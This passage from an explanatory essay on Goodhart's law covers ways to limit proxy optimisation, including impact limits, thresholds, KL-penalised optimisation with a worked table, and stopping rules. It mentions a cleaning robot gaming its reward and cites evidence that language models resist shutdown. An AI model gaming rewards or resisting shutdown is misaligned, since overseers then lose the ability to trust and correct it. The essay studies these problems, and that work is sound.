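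Neth still accepts that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent harm. A city can notice that residents have started complaining about its parks without knowing the parks' exact value, but it has to notice in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires that the robot not change the world too quickly for the human to react. A yearly review might be enough for a road scheme but far too slow for a system that changes its rankings many times a day.

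An AI system might gather some of the missing information itself. Marklund and colleagues suggest that it could ask its designer about outcomes it is unsure of, or learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Leaving everything else alone

A designer could also forbid the optimiser to change anything outside the metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the features missing from the proxy stay constant, and the proxy measures the value of the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. From (3, 3, 6, 6), the recommendation system could use the spare resources to raise revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each, and would then have to stop. Utility would rise from 18 to 19.48.

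The rule also blocks good trades. Here it loses little utility, because the maximum is only 20. But a service that started at (1, 1, 7, 7) would already be using all its resources. The rule would keep its utility at 16, although trading some diversity and well-being for revenue and quality could raise it to 20. A city under the same rule could retime its traffic lights but couldn't replace a strip of lawn with a bus lane, even if nearly every resident wanted the lane.

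The rule is also hard to apply, because there are many unmentioned features and the designer doesn't know them all. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by limiting an AI system's overall effect on the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. Such a limit would also discourage good side effects, such as quicker journeys for ambulances.

An impact limit offers little protection against gaming. The cleaning robot that drops a piece of paper and picks it up again leaves the office as it was, so the limit would permit the trick. It might even encourage it, since real cleaning changes more of the room.

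### Pushing less hard

The remaining option is to optimise the same imperfect metric less, for example by setting a threshold to reach instead of a quantity to maximise. Manheim suggests that a bonus for reaching a sales target is less likely to make staff steal credit from each other or harass customers than a reward for every sale. But a threshold can cause trouble too. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines began to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and Manheim thinks some crews may now be more overworked than before.

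Neth describes a more flexible approach, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and start to optimise it. They can't measure true utility, but they may have a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse. If things get worse, they stop, try to build a better proxy and start again. This may never lead to the best state, and the first step may do harm, but it prevents a long decline.

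Researchers have studied the same idea mathematically in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to earn a numerical reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxy rewards in many small simulated worlds, making each proxy by blending the true reward with a randomly chosen one. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation increased. They also derived a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall.

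According to Marklund and colleagues, developers now commonly limit optimisation by stopping training early or penalising a system for moving too far from its original behaviour. Developers often apply such a penalty to large language models.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind can make even a very poor objective useful. In their model, an agent starts by choosing at random among the plans that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's values. It then adjusts the probabilities to maximise

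λ × (expected proxy score) − (distance from the starting probabilities),

where λ is the optimisation pressure and the distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The solution is to multiply each plan's starting probability by e<sup>λ × score</sup> and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. When λ is small, the agent only leans towards plans with high scores. When λ is large, it almost always picks the plan with the highest score.

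The theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law", holds for any amount of information about the designer's values, however small. There is always some proxy containing no more than that amount, and some positive λ, for which the agent does better on average than it did at the start. The theorem applies only when the numbers of plans and outcomes are finite and the starting plans sometimes differ in true value.

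An invented example shows how the result depends on λ. At first, the agent is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. Five hundred are good, with a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1. Another 499 are useless and score 0 on both. The last is a disaster, with a true value of −1 but a proxy score of 5.

| Pressure λ | Average true value | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
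| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 7.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 40% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 84% |
| 3 | −0.99 | 99.7% |

Moderate pressure improves the average, but strong pressure ruins it. The average can also be misleading, because at λ = 1 it is still well above where it started even though the disaster is 74 times as likely.

The theorem's proof assumes a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise, so it doesn't show that every poor proxy helps. For very small λ, the gain depends on the covariance between proxy and true value across the starting plans, which is positive for this proxy. If higher-scoring starting plans tended to be worse, even slight optimisation would do harm.

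This calculation doesn't depend on why the proxy is wrong. A lower λ makes the agent less likely to choose the disastrous plan, whether the plan's score is faked or the score is real but the plan destroys something the proxy leaves out. The same is often true of people, since a smaller bonus gives them less reason to falsify records or neglect other work.

In some cases, though, reducing the reward helps only if it falls to zero. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's remodelling example, even a tiny reward for punctuality draws all the effort away from quality. Likewise, someone who can falsify a record without effort, expense or risk has a reason to do it for any bonus, however small.

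### Knowing when to stop

No one can tell from the proxy alone when to stop optimising. In the earlier example, where x and y shared a pool of 20 units, raising x from 10 to 20 lowered a true value of x + 2y from 30 to 20. If the true value had been x + ½y, the same change would have raised it from 15 to 20, but the proxy, x, would have risen by the same amount. An optimiser that always stopped at 10 would avoid the loss in the first case but miss the gain in the second.

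Stopping a little too early or too late may not matter much. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for picking the highest-scoring of n answers, d is the distance from the language model's usual answers. With the invented values used earlier, the gain in the true score peaks at 1 when d is 2, and stopping when d is 1 or 3 still gives a gain of 0.75.

Both problems have to be detected from outside the metric, but in different ways. An independent measure of the same thing, such as Chicago's retest in reading, can expose gaming but not the loss of science lessons. To detect that kind of harm, someone has to examine features the metric doesn't cover, and they may not know which ones to examine.

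Neth lists further difficulties. The harm may be delayed, as it was in the spruce forests. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while the optimisation is still doing good. People may see the harm but have legal or institutional reasons to continue. With an AI system, they also need to be able to switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

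Manheim suggests using some measures only for diagnosis, without attaching rewards to them. He compares them to a noise from a car engine, which is a good sign that something is wrong but rarely reveals what. Keeping these measures separate from rewards is difficult. Researchers found a British reading check for young children useful for identifying those at risk of falling behind, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. Schools then have a reason to raise the score itself, and it becomes less useful as a warning.
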